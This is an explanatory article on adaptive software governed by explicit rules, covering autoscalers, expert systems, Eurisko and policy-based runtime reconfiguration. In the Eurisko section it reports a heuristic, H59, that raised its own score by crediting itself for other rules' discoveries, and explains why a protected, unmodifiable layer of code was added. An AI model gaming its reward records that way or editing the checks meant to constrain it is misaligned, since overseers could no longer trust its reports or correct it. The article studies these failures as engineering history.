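# Rule-governed adaptation: systems that learn or reconfigure themselves under explicit rules

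## How explicit rules can govern a system that changes itself

An adaptive system changes its own structure, settings or behaviour while it is in use. For example, a website may start extra copies of its server program when traffic rises, or a software assistant may rewrite its own instructions after failing a task. In a rule-governed adaptive system, explicit statements that a person can read determine which changes happen. Designs of this kind from 1976 to 2026 include a program that rewrote its own heuristics, software that reconfigures itself while running, controllers for traffic lights and heating, learning programs constrained by engineers' knowledge, and agents built on language models.

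Much of the engineering work on such systems goes back to concerns about software complexity. In October 2001 IBM released a manifesto warning that software had grown to tens of millions of lines of code and needed scarce, skilled people to install, tune and maintain it. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed that administrators set high-level objectives and leave the machines to work out how to meet them.

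### The managing system and its loop

Engineers usually divide an adaptive system into a managed system, which does the work users want done, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system and decides how to change it. Kephart and Chess gave the managing system a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that draw on a shared store of knowledge. The loop is usually called MAPE-K, after the initials, and *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still organises its survey of the field around it.

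One example is the autoscaler in Kubernetes, a program for running software across many machines. By default, it repeats its loop every 15 seconds, according to the documentation page *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*. Suppose a shop's busy website runs as four identical copies, and the operator has set a target of 60% processor use.

In the monitoring step the autoscaler collects the processor use of each copy and takes the average, say 90%. In the analysis step it divides that figure by the target, which gives 1.5. A ratio within 10% of 1 would lead to no action, but 1.5 is well outside. Planning is one line of arithmetic:

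copies wanted = copies now × (measured use ÷ target use), rounded up

Here the result is 4 × 1.5 = 6 copies. If the operator has allowed at most five, the limit reduces this to five. The new copies start in the execution step. The shared knowledge consists of the target, the limits and the recent recommendations. When scaling down, the autoscaler uses the highest recommendation from the past five minutes, so a brief lull does not remove copies the site is about to need again.

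The loop also applies to physical machines. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the managed system is a drone. Monitoring shows that the drone's energy is low, analysis triggers an adaptation, and the resulting plan is to abandon the mission and land safely.

### Rules, expert systems, learners and agents

A condition-action rule specifies an action to take when a condition holds. If the action changes the system itself, the rule is an adaptation rule. The stored rules together form the rule base. A simple interpreter compares every rule with the current facts, picks one that matches, carries out its action, and repeats until no rule matches.

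Expert systems made this format famous. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, defined an expert system as a program intended to embody an expert's knowledge and ability in some domain. His main example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial blood infections and meningitis. MYCIN was not adaptive, since its rules did not change while physicians consulted it, but its builders and critics worked out much of what people now know about how rule bases fail.

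Reinforcement learning needs no written rules. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that brought more reward. The program usually stores what it learns in a table of numbers or in the weights of a neural network, where no single entry can be read as a rule pairing a condition with an action.

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. The surrounding software gives the model a task, carries out the action the model generates (a web search, a command, a piece of code), returns the result to the model and repeats. Such an agent can write rules in plain language as easily as it can follow them, so a learning system can again use rules that people can read.

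### Three jobs for a rule

Explicit rules are most familiar as a way to choose which change a system makes. The autoscaler's formula is one example. The "configuration rules" in *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) are another, and each pairs a condition with an operation such as creating, deleting or moving a component.

A rule can also be a constraint, a condition that no change may violate, regardless of what proposed the change. The operator's ceiling of five copies is one example. Sifakis separates critical properties, which must hold at all times, from best-effort goals such as saving resources. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) presents a current example, a framework for groups of language-model agents in which policies specify which aspects of execution the framework may modify. Constraints are useful in practice because they can confine a learner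 whose inner workings nobody can read, provided that checking its proposed actions is enough to detect a violation.

Finally, a system can learn the rules themselves. Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, list generating and updating adaptation rules among the uses of machine learning in the field. A person can read a learned rule, but no person wrote it, so its quality depends on how it is checked before use. Kephart and Chess sketched a way to check software upgrades. In their example, an accounting system installs five new modules and runs regression tests. Three modules give faulty output, so the system reverts to its old version while a diagnostic component works out which module is to blame. The tests are a gate, a check that a change must pass before it takes lasting effect, and the return to the old version is a rollback. The same scheme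 could apply to a rule that the system had just written for itself.

### What inspection means in practice

People often call rules transparent, a description that covers at least four separate activities, the simplest of which is reading the rules. ONCOCIN, an expert system at Stanford's cancer clinic, recommended treatment for patients on experimental protocols. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe print one of its rules, which an oncologist who has never programmed can read and object to: for drugs in two named combinations, if this is the first cycle after an aborted one and the blood counts do not call for a reduction, then the dose is 75% of the previous dose.

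The oncologist cannot see why the figure is 75. William Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes the same problem in MYCIN, where a rule links data to a conclusion but the rule base leaves out the medical model that justifies the link. Provenance, the record of where a rule came from and why someone accepted it, can supply some of the missing justification if someone keeps that record.

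Tracing starts with a decision and works back to the rules behind it. EMYCIN, the general toolkit that grew out of MYCIN, could produce an explanation at the end of a consultation. It could also compare the outcome with a stored correct answer and list why it had not reached the right conclusion. Tracing gets harder as the rules become more abstract. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall, but also to magnify any mistake in the goals people set. They thought such mistakes would be very difficult to trace because policies affect behaviour indirectly.

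A program can also check a rule base before anyone relies on it. Suwa and colleagues wrote one for ONCOCIN. It collects all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, lists every combination of their conditions, and shows which rules apply to each. In their worked example, the dose of one drug depended on three conditions with two values each, giving eight combinations. Two combinations had no rule, and a third had two rules of equal standing that gave different doses. Elsewhere, two rules duplicated each other. The checker also looks for subsumption, where one rule repeats another's conclusion under narrower conditions. Periodic runs during ONCOCIN's development revealed rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program, CHECK, which added tests for circular rules and dead-end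 clauses.

The last activity is removal. An engineer can delete one bad rule and leave the others alone, which has no simple counterpart in a neural network. Duplicate rules complicate this, though. As Suwa and colleagues point out, in a system that adds up evidence from several rules, duplicates count the same evidence twice and inflate the system's conclusions from the start. In a system that stops at the first rule to succeed, as ONCOCIN did, a duplicate causes no trouble until an engineer revises or deletes one copy and wrongly believes the old behaviour is gone, while the other copy remains in force.

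### How rules fail

A coverage gap is a situation in which no rule applies, like the two empty combinations in the ONCOCIN table. The result depends on the system's fallback, which is what it does when it has no rule or no approved change to act on. ONCOCIN had default rules, which it tried only after all the ordinary ones had failed. When the Kubernetes autoscaler is missing one of several measurements, its fallback is to remove no copies, even if the other measurements point to fewer, though it may still add copies. The result also depends on what the missing rule was for, because a system without a rule for choosing changes may simply stay as it is, while a missing constraint lets a harmful change through.

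A rule misfires when it applies but makes the wrong change for the situation. McCarthy's example was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, for whom MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before that. Misfires can also happen in server software. A program that is still starting up can use a lot of processor time for reasons unrelated to visitors, so the autoscaler's designers had to keep those readings from counting as demand.

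A rule conflict arises when two or more rules apply and require incompatible changes. Resolving it requires a tie-breaker, which is a judgement about which mistake would do less harm. When the processor rule requires five copies and the memory rule requires eight, the autoscaler runs eight, which risks wasting money rather than slowing the site.

The hardest failure to repair is a situation that the rules' vocabulary cannot express. McCarthy listed what MYCIN could hold information about: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. The list did not include illness or death, which partly explains the cholera advice, since no rule could compare how long a cure would take with how soon the patient might die. MYCIN also had no terms for new bacteria. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and it responded to an unfamiliar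 organism with "unrecognized response".

Some of these failures are easier to detect than others. An interpreter can detect that no rule matches, or that two matching rules disagree, and raise an alarm. A misfire looks like normal operation, and a vocabulary problem often does too. For example, if a website is slow because its database has jammed, processor use may be low, and an autoscaler that measures only processor use would remove servers as if traffic were low. A checker like ONCOCIN's can't detect vocabulary problems, because it builds its table from the conditions that existing rules mention.

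### How much a rule base covers

ONCOCIN's checker had eight rows to display for three two-valued conditions, one for each combination of values. Each additional condition doubles the number of combinations, so twenty conditions give 2^20, or 1,048,576.

Suppose a rule base for such a system holds 50 rules, and each rule fixes the values of five of the 20 binary conditions and ignores the other 15. Each rule then matches 2^15 = 32,768 situations, or 1 in 32, so 32 rules could cover every situation if none overlapped. But if each rule's five conditions and their required values are chosen independently at random, a rule misses a given situation with probability 31/32, and all 50 miss it with probability (31/32)^50, or about 0.20. Roughly 20% of situations, some 214,000, therefore match no rule.

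Under the same assumptions, about 33% of situations match exactly one rule, a fifth match none, and 47% match two or more, which may conflict. Adding rules covers more situations but also increases overlap. With 100 rules, about 4% of situations are still uncovered. Getting below 1% takes 146 rules, and the average situation then matches between four and five of them.

Nobody writes rules at random, so 20% is not an estimate for any real system. Experts write rules for the cases they expect to meet, and many combinations of conditions cannot occur, such as the pregnant men and alcoholic infants that Suwa and colleagues mention. A careful rule base might therefore miss very few of the situations that come up in practice. Those it does miss will tend to be rare, though, and the experts who wrote the rules have the least experience with rare situations. The calculation also assumes that the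 twenty conditions describe everything that matters.

### Situations nobody anticipated

Researchers disagree about whether an adaptive system can cope with changes its designers did not anticipate. Hezavehi and colleagues surveyed 51 of them, mostly at the field's conferences in 2019 and at a seminar in January 2020. Fifteen (29%) agreed that such systems can deal only with anticipated changes, and 36 (71%) disagreed.

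Of the fifteen, nine argued that a system cannot monitor what nobody anticipated, and six that it cannot adapt to changes it was not built for. Of the thirty-six, twenty-three pointed to some method that might work, such as learning or evolutionary search, and six said it depended on the kind and extent of the change. The remaining seven disagreed on principle, though one added that the field had not yet fully reached the goal. The 71% therefore includes a good deal of aspiration. The survey shows what people who build these systems for a living believed possible around 2020, but it did not test any system.

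Part of the dispute is also about definitions. Some respondents counted a drop in performance as awareness of an unanticipated change, while others wanted the system to identify the cause. Four named a signal that any rule interpreter can give, "no matching rule in the knowledge base". For the system's response, nine answers proposed adapting existing actions, four proposed synthesising new ones, and three proposed a default, fail-safe action, which requires no understanding of the situation. If switching to a safe mode counts as coping, then a purely rule-based system can cope with many changes its designers never imagined, though it will stop work more often than necessary.

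Dusparic and Cardozo (2021) argue in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* that learning is the key to doing anything better than stopping in an unknown situation. They distinguish known unknowns, which a system has not met but has some mechanism for handling, from unknown unknowns, which neither the system nor its designers foresaw. Nobody can define behaviour in advance for an unknown unknown, so the system has to work out what to do while running.

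Their paper is a position statement without experiments, and much of it lists what learning could not yet do. A system may lack the sensors to detect a new situation or any internal way to represent it, which is the vocabulary problem MYCIN had. Learning a response from scratch in live operation could badly hurt performance, so they suggest starting from stored behaviour that worked in a similar situation, which requires a reliable measure of similarity. Old adaptations can conflict when combined. Sometimes the system cannot achieve its original goal and needs a substitute. The case for learning shows that fixed rules are insufficient for producing new behaviour, but it leaves open whether rules should still limit what a learner may do.

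Dusparic and Cardozo allow for such limits. They suggest that the specification of a goal could include whether the system may modify it, which is in effect a constraint. They also hold that encoding ethical principles should come before giving systems the means to direct themselves in all circumstances.

Language models have since eased one of these difficulties. A model trained on a wide range of text can describe situations for which no engineer defined a variable, and Li and colleagues survey designs that use this ability in every step of the MAPE-K loop. However, *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (2026) treats the models as adding new kinds of uncertainty, which interact with those already present. In *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues still call it a significant challenge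 to identify systematically, at the design stage, what might go wrong. They built a language-model tool to help engineers do this and tried it with 16 practitioners from four industrial projects.

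## Eurisko: a program whose rules rewrote its rules

Eurisko was a program that searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and a war game. It followed heuristics, rules of thumb that pair a type of situation with an action worth trying. It could apply these heuristics to one another as well as to objects such as numbers or warships. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 and published the main description in 1983. Its managing system and its managed system were largely the same collection of rules, so Eurisko was an early test of what happens when a rule base can edit itself.

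### Why AM stalled

Eurisko grew out of AM (for Automated Mathematician), the program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM started with 243 heuristics and 115 concepts from set theory, according to *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982). One heuristic was that if a test is rarely true, a looser version is worth defining. Two sets picked at random are rarely equal, so AM tried loosening its test for equality. That test took an element from the first set, checked that the second set also contained it, removed it from both, and repeated. Lenat (1983) recounts in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that one of AM's variants left out the check. This variant tested whether two sets have the same number of elements, and it led AM to the idea of number.

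In its longest run, about an hour of processor time, AM defined some 200 new concepts, and Lenat judged about half of them reasonable. They included prime numbers and the conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The quality then collapsed, and AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10% (*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Johnson, 1984).

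One cause was that AM had no heuristics about numbers. When it studied pairs of neighbouring primes, it had to trace their definition back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to the union of sets before it found a concept with specific heuristics attached. Very general rules still matched, so an interpreter would not have reported a coverage gap, but those rules were poor guides to number theory. Lenat later added some plane geometry, and AM soon failed there too. Heuristics written for geometry only delayed the failure.

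The other cause was the length of the definitions. AM stored each concept as a piece of Lisp code and found new concepts by making small edits to that code. Common mathematical ideas are short in Lisp, so a small edit to one often produced another. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits mostly produced rubbish. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* that, in hindsight, this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

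### Heuristics in small pieces

The obvious way to supply the missing heuristics was to apply AM's methods to the heuristics themselves. Lenat tried this from 1976, and "time after time, the results were terrible". Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, many of which were more than a page of code, and a blind edit to that much code nearly always breaks it.

Over the next six years Lenat broke the pages up. He looked for operations that many rules shared and gave each its own labelled slot. For example, many rules printed a message near the end of their run, so he created a slot named ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands there. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. Since every slot had a known purpose and format, a small edit was now much more likely to produce a meaningful rule. Eurisko also defined new kinds of slot, about one for every seven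 heuristics it found.

Eurisko had units, which are records made up of slots, for heuristics, mathematical concepts, weapons and the slots themselves. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, listed what kind of weapon it was and where to find its firing tables. It also held a Worth score from 0 to 1,000. The gun's Worth began at 500 and fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to stop it. A separate score, MyWorth, measured how useful the unit had been to the program. It dropped from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and gained nothing from the comparison.

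Each unit also had a slot named MyCreator, which recorded the person who typed the unit in or the heuristic that produced it. This helped Lenat trace a rule, but it didn't show whether the reasoning behind the rule was sound. For example, Eurisko concluded from the energy gun's failures that a weapon unable to hit anything at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was good advice, although the gun's real problem was armour, not range. Someone reading only the rule would find it sensible and have no reason to suspect that the diagnosis behind it was wrong.

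### Topics, tasks and rules

Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes, hours or, rarely, days. Lenat wanted long stretches because discoveries in a field tend to come in bursts, and a program that left at the first lull would make only superficial discoveries. The middle loop chose a task from the topic's agenda, such as finding examples of a newly defined kind of number. The inner loop chose a heuristic relevant to that task and ran it.

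In each loop, Eurisko selected something to do, did it and then reviewed what had happened. Its agenda listed tasks with the reasons for doing them. Before starting the top task, Eurisko re-evaluated those reasons, and if they no longer held, the task moved down the agenda and the next one took its place. After running a task, Eurisko recorded the time and memory used and the new units created. It usually put a failed task back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help the next attempt succeed.

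Eurisko also varied its procedure for running the rules. If time was short, it checked early whether it had time to run a rule. If many rules might apply, it first ranked them, preferring specific rules to general ones and rules with high Worth to those with low Worth, other things being equal. Lenat wrote that the user "can request but never demand", because a request to change a concept became another task on the agenda, with very high priority but no guarantee of coming first.

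### One rule changes another

Lenat describes how Eurisko generalised one of its own heuristics, H12. It had used H12 many times, and another heuristic was to generalise any operation with a long record of success, so generalising H12 became a task. When Eurisko reached that task, it used a third heuristic to examine H12's first, quick test of whether H12 might be relevant. The test joined several conditions with AND, so Eurisko made a copy of H12, called H12', that joined them with OR instead.

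H12' passed the quick test much more often than H12 but passed the full test of relevance no more often, so it only wasted time. Eurisko detected this, deleted H12' and wrote several new heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in the IF slots of a heuristic, another prohibited generalising the quick test at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each one only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. The first survived permanently, as did a variant of the second.

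In this sequence the change took effect before the program judged it, the reverse of the order a gate uses. This order worked because the only harm H12' did was to waste time.

An experiment in the 1982 paper gives a better idea of the usual yield. Under heuristic H13, if something was only occasionally useful, it was worth creating more specialised versions of it. H13 was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied it to itself. Lenat sorted the new heuristics by hand, then restarted the program with the four that had earned the highest Worth.

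| New heuristics derived from H13 | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| More specialised and potentially more useful | 2 | 2 |
| Looked more specialised but were not | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often, with the same effect | 180 | 9 |
| So specialised that they would never apply | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |

The four additions cut the work from 500 tasks to 75 and the processor time from 34 minutes to 9. Two were narrower versions of H13 that replaced it, one protected AND in the IF parts of rules, and the last was a better test for duplicates. They removed most of the useless offspring but hardly any of the harmful ones, so the harmful share rose from under 2% to about 10%. In both runs, harmful rules outnumbered useful ones. Lenat found that he could remove the harmful rules only by writing more pruning rules himself.

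By 1983 Lenat was more optimistic and reported that edits to heuristics now produced a high percentage of winners. He gave no matching table, but he reported that in about 500 hours of work on mathematics Eurisko considered another thousand concepts and found 200 interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat attributed this partly to how thoroughly people had already explored those subjects.

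### What explicit control made possible

The loops were also units in the knowledge base, and Lenat reports three benefits from this. The first was explanation, since a user could interrupt Eurisko and ask what the current function was for, why the program had called it and how long it usually took.

The second was that the program could enforce its own design assumptions. For example, the quick test of relevance was only useful if it ran much faster than the full test. Eurisko timed both, so it could find and correct rules whose quick test was slower. Lenat says this happened many times with rules that other heuristics had written, and he expected it to help with rules from new human users who only partly understood what each slot was for.

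The third benefit was the detection of endless loops. Eurisko recorded the average time and memory each function needed, and their variation, so it could detect when something was running unusually long even if the code contained no obvious loop. But self-modification was also a source of loops. Lenat wrote in 1982 that on very long runs the program kept producing new ones, such as a mutant rule that changed the situation so that the same rule would soon fire again. Detecting and breaking these loops took up much of his effort at the time.

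Lenat originally made the control structure explicit so that Eurisko could improve its own control code, but he admits that this "has always resulted in bugs". He attributes the bugs to the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

Eurisko's edits to other parts of its code show why this was so hard. Lisp has two equality tests: EQ, which is fast but strict, and EQUAL, which is slower and more tolerant. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and began swapping one for the other in its own code. Most changes from EQ to EQUAL were useless, and most from EQUAL to EQ introduced bugs, but a few swaps improved the program. The same work exposed a flaw in that version of Lisp that made EQUAL needlessly slow. Lenat concluded that large programs are delicately engineered, so a random change is likely to cause an error. Eurisko succeeded at programming only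 with functions that he had already divided into slots.

### Unearned credit and a rule against rules

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see why it was so valuable. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so the scoring system rewarded it for other rules' work.

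The 1982 paper has an earlier account of what seems to be the same rule. In that account, the heuristic did nothing useful, but just before the program assigned credit and blame, the heuristic put its name on new concepts with high Worth. Lenat remarks that nothing was wrong with this policy "except that in the long run it fails to lead to better results". Johnson described it as a heuristic that had, in effect, learned how to cheat, but Lenat's accounts do not require anything so deliberate. A program that generates many variants and keeps the ones with high scores will also keep a variant that raises its score by editing the records, in this case the records meant to show where good ideas came from.

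This problem was hard to fix from inside the rule base because, as Lenat explains, the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify, though he does not list what it contained. Some later designs go further and place the approval of a change outside the system that proposes it.

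The protected code partly conflicted with one of Lenat's principles. He had argued against separating rules about rules from ordinary rules, since the same heuristic could often work on both. Heuristics could still edit heuristics, but Lenat now had to limit what the program could change. He did this only after a rule had exploited the lack of such a limit.

The second strange bug came out of what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment". Eurisko produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko deleted it as one of the first, which Lenat attributes to luck. If Eurisko had started with other heuristics, it could have destroyed much of its own work before reaching this one, and Lenat mentions no rollback that would have restored it.

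### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of up to 100 warships. A ship had about 50 adjustable features, and the rules for costs and combat filled well over a hundred pages. Most battles needed little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

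Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game and supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko then altered fleets, pitted them against each other in simulation, and looked for differences that might explain which won. It turned these differences into candidate design rules and checked the rules against recorded battles. If several survived, it built new fleets to test them against each other. By Johnson's count, it ran about 10,000 simulated battles, each lasting two to thirty minutes.

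After every 12 hours or so of machine time, Lenat read through Eurisko's results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He split the credit for the tournament victory about 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. The program came up with all the unusual designs, while Lenat recognised the value of some that it had overlooked and caught faulty rules that would otherwise have wasted a lot of time. The tournament was therefore won by a system in which a person regularly approved and deleted rules.

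The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Nearly everybody else brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships and its opponent lost 5 in the first exchange of fire, leaving 81 against 15. After four exchanges 46 ships faced 1, and the fifth ended the battle. The fleet also included a tiny, very agile ship that no normal weapon could hit. Eurisko found this idea in a simulated battle where one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the other side could not destroy. Lenat, who had never played the game before the tournament, won all six rounds.

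The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with fast ships that had no armour. Many of its detailed design rules were now useless, but more general ones still applied, such as a rule to choose nearly, but not quite, extreme values. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then asked him not to return and said they would discontinue the tournaments if he won a third time.

Lenat admits that Eurisko found loopholes in the game, not principles of naval design. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The game's designers had been careful enough to build a detailed mathematical model of it, which convinced them that the best possible fleet was about 20 giant ships. Their rules still failed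 in a situation they had not anticipated, and it took a long automated search for high scores to find it. The same kind of search produced H59, but that loophole was in Eurisko's own scoring.

### The dispute over AM and Eurisko

The tournament cannot show how much Eurisko's self-written heuristics contributed, because Lenat did not enter a fleet designed without them. The closest comparison is his simulation of biological evolution, in which animals hardly improved under random mutation but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. He gives no figures for either condition.

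Critics first raised this kind of problem about AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as a case study of a wider habit in artificial intelligence of building large, impressive programs without clearly stating their theoretical content. They wrote that AM's techniques were somewhat obscure despite its performance. This is a serious objection for anyone who values readable rules, because an English rule printed in a paper describes the program only if the code does what the English says.

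Lenat and Brown's reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, directly followed the critique in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They concede that discovering new heuristics had proved much harder than Lenat expected and had only just begun to succeed. They attribute the programs' behaviour to the way they represented knowledge, and ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. This is a better account of why AM worked and then stopped than the earlier claim that a large body of heuristics was enough, but it does little to settle whether the published rules matched the code.

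Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, partly rebuilt both programs and made a more specific criticism. In *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), he argues that a discovery program can continue only if its methods can work on their own results. AM's step from sets to numbers failed this test. One procedure replaced every element of a collection with the same token, so that collections of equal size became identical. Lenat named the resulting rows of tokens "Numbers". According to Haase, the program had only a special type of collection, and Lenat connected it with quantity. The procedure could do nothing further with the tokens, and AM never used it again.

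Haase considered Ritchie and Hanna's criticism careful, but he also praised Lenat for going back to a celebrated program to find out why it had failed, which he thought rare in the field. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich disagreed in a message to the mailing list AI Digest, calling AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. Haase has the better case on whether Lenat followed up at all, since Lenat built Eurisko on a diagnosis of AM's failure. But Dietterich's complaint still applies to Eurisko's own results, for which the evidence is mostly Lenat's reports. Outsiders can now check more of those results because in late 2023 a programmer writing as White_Flame found the source code of both programs in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files.

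### AERA: deciding in advance what stays fixed

Thirty years after Eurisko, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) described AERA, a design that has a protected part from the start. An AERA system begins with a small amount of code from its designers, called a seed. While running, it builds models of itself and its surroundings, adds components it has learned, discards those that perform badly and can rewrite its own structure. The designers fix its mission and the constraints it must respect. They also prevent it from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because a system that could change that part might get around the constraints. Lenat protected part of Eurisko in response to H59, whereas AERA's designers tried to anticipate what could go wrong. They built a prototype that learned to hold real-time conversations with people, using several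 channels of communication at once, by observing such conversations. This was a single demanding task, while the design is meant for systems that can learn many unfamiliar tasks in many unfamiliar environments.

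## Georgas and Taylor: an expert system that reconfigures running software

Eurisko's rules were part of the program they changed, but Georgas and Taylor (2004), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Approach to Architectural Adaptation Management*, keep the adaptation rules in a separate expert system. This system receives reports about an ordinary program built from replaceable parts. When a rule applies, it requests a change to those parts, and other tools make the change while the program keeps running.

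Georgas and Taylor were responding to the fact that programmers usually buried adaptation rules deep in a program's code, or fixed them at design time as responses to situations they had predicted. *Policy-Based Self-Adaptive Architectures* (Georgas and Taylor, 2008) uses the Deep Space 1 mission to show how much work an unforeseen change could take. This experimental NASA spacecraft, launched in 1998, lost the star tracker it needed for navigation. The mission team got other instruments to do the job, but it took four months and they had to replace almost all of the flight software.

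Georgas and Taylor first called their approach Knowledge-Based Architectural Adaptation Management (KBAAM). By 2008 they had changed "knowledge-based" to "policy-based" (PBAAM), which they thought described it better, although an expert system still ran the rules.

### The model and the policies

The expert system works on an architectural model, which describes the program's structure. The model lists the components that do the program's work, the connectors that carry messages between them, and the links that attach components and connectors to each other. The model stays with the program after deployment, and a separate tool keeps them consistent. If someone deletes a component from the model, the tool removes the matching part of the running program. A rule can therefore change the program by editing the model.

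An observation is a recorded fact about the system, and a response is a change to make to it. Some observations, such as a component's failure or an unanswered request, make sense for any program built from components. The architect must define others, such as a low battery, for a particular system.

A policy is an adaptation rule with an identifier, an optional description in plain words, at least one observation and at least one response. When all of a policy's observations hold, the expert system requests all of its responses. Because each policy is a separate entry, a person can add, edit or delete one without changing the program's code or stopping the program.

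### The path of one change

The 2009 version of the design, which Georgas and Taylor describe in *Policy-Based Architectural Adaptation Management*, handles a change in six steps:

1. Probes in the running program, or the components themselves, send observations to the adaptation manager.
2. The adaptation manager runs the policies on JESS, a standard expert-system shell for Java, and collects the responses of any policy that applies.
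3. The constraint manager checks the proposed changes against a list of structural constraints and returns those it allows.
4. The adaptation manager sends the allowed changes to the model manager, which edits the architectural model.
5. The runtime manager makes the same changes to the running program.
6. The configuration manager records the new arrangement in a graph of all the arrangements the program has had.

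The third step is a gate, and the record from the sixth makes rollback possible.

### A policy for a low battery

The worked example in the 2004 paper is a relay node in a sensor network. The sensors around it have very short-range radios, so the node receives their readings and transmits them over a longer distance. Data goes from the receiver through a connector, C1, to the transmitter, T. Continuous transmission drains the battery, so the architect writes a policy named switch_to_burst, which makes the node store readings and send them in batches.

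| Line of the policy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Observation LowBattery | The policy applies once the system has recorded a low battery |
| Response AddComponent(B) | Adds a data buffer, B, which stores readings until they reach a set amount |
| Response RemoveLink(C1, T) | Cuts the direct route to the transmitter |
| Response AddLink(C1, B) | Sends incoming readings to the buffer |
| Response AddLink(B, C2) | Attaches the buffer to a second connector, C2 |
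| Response AddLink(C2, T) | Attaches C2 to the transmitter, which completes the new route |

The route through C1 to T becomes a route through C1, B and C2 to T, and the radio transmits only when the buffer is full.

An engineer can check much of the policy's behavior by reading it. No line creates C2, so the policy works only if the model already contains that connector. No line reverses the change either, so if someone replaces the battery, the node will keep sending in bursts until another policy or a person restores the direct route.

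The policy does not give the charge level that counts as low or the amount of data that fills the buffer, so an engineer who wants to know how late a reading might arrive has to look elsewhere in the system.

### Policies that change policies

The responses listed in 2004 include AddPolicy and RemovePolicy, so a policy for low batteries could also remove a policy that raises the transmission rate when traffic is heavy. *Knowledge-Based Architectural Adaptation Management for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Georgas's one-page summary of the project, describes the aim as building systems that adapt themselves and can also change how they adapt.

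This self-modification is much more limited than Eurisko's, because the published design has no step that writes policies. AddPolicy activates a policy that someone has already written, so a person could in principle read every policy before the system used it.

Reading the policies one at a time would not show how they behave together, though. If policies can switch ten other policies on and off, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible rule bases. A checker like ONCOCIN's examines one rule base at a time, so it would have to run again after every switch, or on all 1,024 in advance.

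The 2009 paper describes a narrower set of responses, limited to adding, removing, connecting and disconnecting parts of the program. The tools still support changing policies at runtime, but the paper no longer lists such changes as responses a policy can make.

### Preventing and undoing bad changes

Georgas and Taylor concede that policies which can change at any time interact in ways that are hard to predict, and they describe expert systems as unpredictable. Suppose the relay node had a second policy that removed the buffer whenever an urgent reading arrived. If the battery was low at the time, the two policies would conflict, and the outcome could depend on which ran last. Georgas and Taylor propose handling this unpredictability outside the policies, with some facilities that limit what any combination of policies can do to the program and others that help people recover from a bad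 result.

The constraint manager limits how the system can reconfigure itself. A constraint for the relay node might require an unbroken route from receiver to transmitter. The five responses in switch_to_burst together satisfy this constraint, but the second response violates it if the system checks that response alone. This is a good reason to treat a policy's responses as one transaction, and the 2004 design calls for transactions.

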